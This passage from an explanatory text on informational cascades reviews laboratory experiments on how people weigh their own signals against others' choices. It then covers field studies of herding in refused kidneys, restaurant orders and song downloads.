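The difference between 0.61 and 0.68 can decide whether a cascade starts with the third person. Suppose that accuracy is 2/3, Ann and Bob have made the same guess, and Carol's signal disagrees. If Bob would have followed his own signal 85 percent of the time when indifferent, as participants did in the long lines, the odds that Carol's signal is wrong are about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 0.62. By Weizsäcker's estimate of 0.68, a typical person in Carol's position would stick with her signal, and a cascade would not start until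 more people had agreed. By the corrected estimate of 0.61, she would just about follow Ann and Bob.

### Why do people lean on their own signals?

People may overestimate the accuracy of their own signals. They may doubt that others reason well, and so see little information in earlier choices. Or they may break Bayes' rule by weighting a signal according to whether it agrees with what they already think. All three would lead to the same behaviour in the standard urn game, where researchers see only which urn a person picks.

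Goeree and colleagues tried to separate the first two statistically, by asking how much each improved the fit of their model of people who make mistakes. They measured fit by the log-likelihood, which is higher (closer to zero) when a model makes the observed choices more probable:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes only | −3,650 |
| People also think others make more mistakes than they do | −3,636 |
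| People also overweight their own signals | −3,466 |
| People also differ in how deeply they reason | −3,486 |
| People overweight their own signals and differ in how deeply they reason | −3,411 |

Assuming that people overweight their own signals improves the model's fit far more than assuming a general belief that others are careless. A model with different depths of reasoning fits nearly as well as one with overweighting. In it, some people guess at random, some assume that everyone else guesses at random, and others expect a mixture of these types. People who think that many others guess at random discount others' choices. A model with both overweighting and different depths of reasoning fits best, so the choices alone do not rule out either explanation.

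#### Asking people what they believe

Experimenters can learn more by asking for a belief instead of a choice, because a statement on a continuous scale shows how much weight a person gave to each piece of evidence. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani et al., 2021), participants took turns stating what they thought a good was worth, after seeing the earlier statements and a private signal.

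The researchers compared the statements with the predictions of three models. Rational people would weigh all the evidence correctly. People who neglect redundancy, like Eyster and Rabin's naive observer, would count early signals too many times. Overconfident people would give their own signals too much weight compared with other people's. The overconfidence model fit the results best.

In *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment* (De Filippis and colleagues, 2022), the second person in line stated her belief twice, once after seeing the first person's prediction and again after receiving her own signal. People weighted their own signal correctly when it agreed with their first stated belief and gave it too much weight only when it disagreed. A general tendency to overrate one's own signal therefore can't be the full explanation, because people would then give it too much weight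 in both cases.

Suppose signals in the basic model have an accuracy of 0.7, and Bob, having seen Ann's choice, believes that the option is good with probability 0.7. An H signal should then raise his belief to 0.845, and an L should lower it to 0.5. If he followed the pattern that De Filippis and colleagues found, his belief would rise to about 0.845 after an H but fall below 0.5 after an L. In their explanation, Bob has little reason to question Ann's judgement until his own signal contradicts it, and then he decides that she was probably mistaken.

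This brings back doubt about other people, but only when a person's own signal contradicts the crowd. It also fits the standard experiments well, because an observer can tell whether someone is in a cascade only in that situation, which is also when people overweight their own signals.

#### Is it really about other people's reasoning?

*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people discount others' information even when no reasoning is involved. In the experiments, two people learned relevant facts separately and could share them before making private decisions. Each was much less sensitive to what the other had learned than to equally relevant facts she had learned herself.

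Poor communication between the two doesn't explain the result, which was the same when the experimenter passed on the information perfectly, and even when participants saw the other person's information directly. Someone who has seen a ball drawn from an urn doesn't have to trust anyone's judgement about it. People therefore seem to give extra weight to evidence because they found it themselves. Neither doubt about others' reasoning nor disagreement over how to interpret their choices can explain this.

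The blog post *The Wisdom Of Others* argues that people may also rely on their own clues to look confident when somebody is watching, because copying others makes them appear unsure of their own information and analysis. This motive could matter in a trading room, but it is a less convincing explanation for the participants studied by Conlon and colleagues, whose decisions were private.

#### Imitation when there is nothing to learn

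Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Imitation* that people readily follow others in some circumstances. Groups of eight guessed the majority colour of an urn 20 times, and each person saw a new draw after every guess. Each draw had a 60 percent chance of matching the majority colour. In one version, everyone saw all eight people's draws. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses.

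The guesses could not contain any information beyond the draws, so rational people would have done equally well in both versions. Participants did about 5 percent better on average when they could also see the guesses. The difference came largely from close cases. When the numbers of red and green draws were similar, people chose the more common colour 79 percent of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73 percent if they could not. When one colour was well ahead, they paid almost no attention to what others did.

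Participants apparently used other people's guesses to check their own arithmetic, which they would have little reason to do if they believed that others generally reason badly. This is consistent with the finding that people favour their own private signals, because everyone in this comparison had the same evidence. Together, the experiments suggest that people accept help with interpreting evidence more readily than they accept somebody else's evidence.

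Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which each person's draws were private. People who could see the others' guesses did significantly better than people who could see only their own draws, so they learned something from those guesses. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although larger groups did do better when all the draws were public. The larger groups had more evidence between them, but their members' guesses did not reveal the extra evidence, much as in the classic model.

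### Do people correct for overlapping evidence?

The evidence so far shows people using too little of what others know. When earlier choices rest on the same evidence, people may instead count that evidence several times. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested this in a 2018 experiment that Agranov and colleagues describe. Participants acted one at a time in one version, while in the other, four people acted at once in each period and saw only the choices from earlier periods.

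The second version is harder because later reports repeat earlier evidence. Suppose each person reports the net count of all the evidence she knows about, and the first four people have three H signals and one L between them. Their reports add up to 2. Each of the next four people starts from this total and adds her own signal. If they have one H and three Ls, they report 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, but the true net count of all eight signals is 0. To find it, someone in the third period must add up the four latest reports and subtract the first group's total three times, because those reports include it four times and it should count only once.

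She must therefore move against what the first four people reported. Participants rarely did this in the experiment. In the version with four people at a time, they would have done much better on average by relying only on their own signals.

The two findings are compatible, because a person can underweight each earlier choice and still overweight a long series of choices that all derive from the same few signals. Laboratory results give only limited support to the rational account of herding, since naive and rational people make the same choices in the two-action model.

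### What do studies outside the laboratory show?

The best field studies can show that people respond to earlier choices, and sometimes why, but it is much harder to show that anyone has stopped using their own information.

#### Refused kidneys

A patient in the United States who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor can tell from her place in the queue that others have turned it down. Zhang studied these decisions in *The Sound of Silence* (2010) and found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse too. Usable kidneys went to waste despite a severe shortage.

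Patients have no wish to conform and gain nothing from doing what strangers did, so the usual alternatives to learning are weak explanations here. The main remaining alternative is that doctors see defects in a kidney that the data don't record. Patients would then repeatedly refuse a bad kidney even if they ignored earlier refusals, and Zhang has to rely on a statistical model to separate this from learning.

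Zhang's study is good evidence that people learn from others' choices. It doesn't establish a true cascade, in which a patient would refuse a kidney regardless of her own doctor's opinion of it. Some patients accept kidneys that many others have refused, so private information and personal need evidently still affect some decisions.

Many of the refusals were also for reasons that would not have applied to the next patient, such as a poor match in age or size. Zhang's simulations indicate that patients would make better use of the available kidneys if they knew why others had refused. This supports the earlier proposal to publish reasons as well as actions.

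Employers can draw a similar conclusion about a job applicant from a gap in her record, which suggests that other employers have turned her down. Here researchers can rule out hidden defects by sending out invented applications and randomly varying the length of unemployment. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite such field experiments, in which employers drew negative conclusions from longer unemployment. These experiments also show learning from others' presumed choices, but they don't show that employers ignored everything else in the application.

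#### Popular dishes

In *Observational Learning* (2009), Cai, Chen and Fang randomised the displays on tables at a restaurant chain in Beijing. Some tables displayed the five most popular dishes, others displayed five dishes without mentioning popularity, and the rest had no display. The second display tested whether people order a dish simply because a display draws attention to it.

Orders for the five most popular dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent when diners knew those dishes were popular. Displaying dishes without indicating their popularity had no significant effect. Because tables were randomly assigned to displays, differences between the diners can't explain the result.

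Two details count against another possible explanation, that diners wanted to eat what other people eat. There was modest evidence that the effect was larger among less frequent visitors, who knew less about the menu. Diners who saw the list of popular dishes were also more satisfied with their meals, as one would expect if the list helped them find food they liked.

This is the clearest case of learning from others among the field studies here, but it is not a cascade. Even with a 20 percent increase, many diners ordered something else, so their own tastes and information still mattered. The researchers also did not follow a line of people, each reacting to the one before.

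#### Downloaded songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied choices that do build on one another. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they created a website where 14,341 people could listen to unfamiliar songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The website assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

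All the worlds offered the same songs and started with no downloads, so any difference between them had to come from chance and from how people reacted to one another. When people could see the download counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by how they did among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of success.

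This is unusually direct evidence of path dependence, because researchers normally cannot rerun history to see whether a success was an accident. It shows less about why people followed one another, since they may have taken downloads as a sign of quality, wanted to know the songs that others knew, or just clicked on whatever was at the top of the list.

The experiment does not show a true cascade, because people could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it and so had their own opinions to go by. The counts probably had much of their influence earlier, by affecting which songs people listened to. People can't discover that they like a song they never play, so a wrong ranking can survive even if every listener judges honestly.

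In a follow-up experiment published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People followed the counts, yet those who heard a good song still acted on what they heard, and their downloads gradually corrected the ranking.
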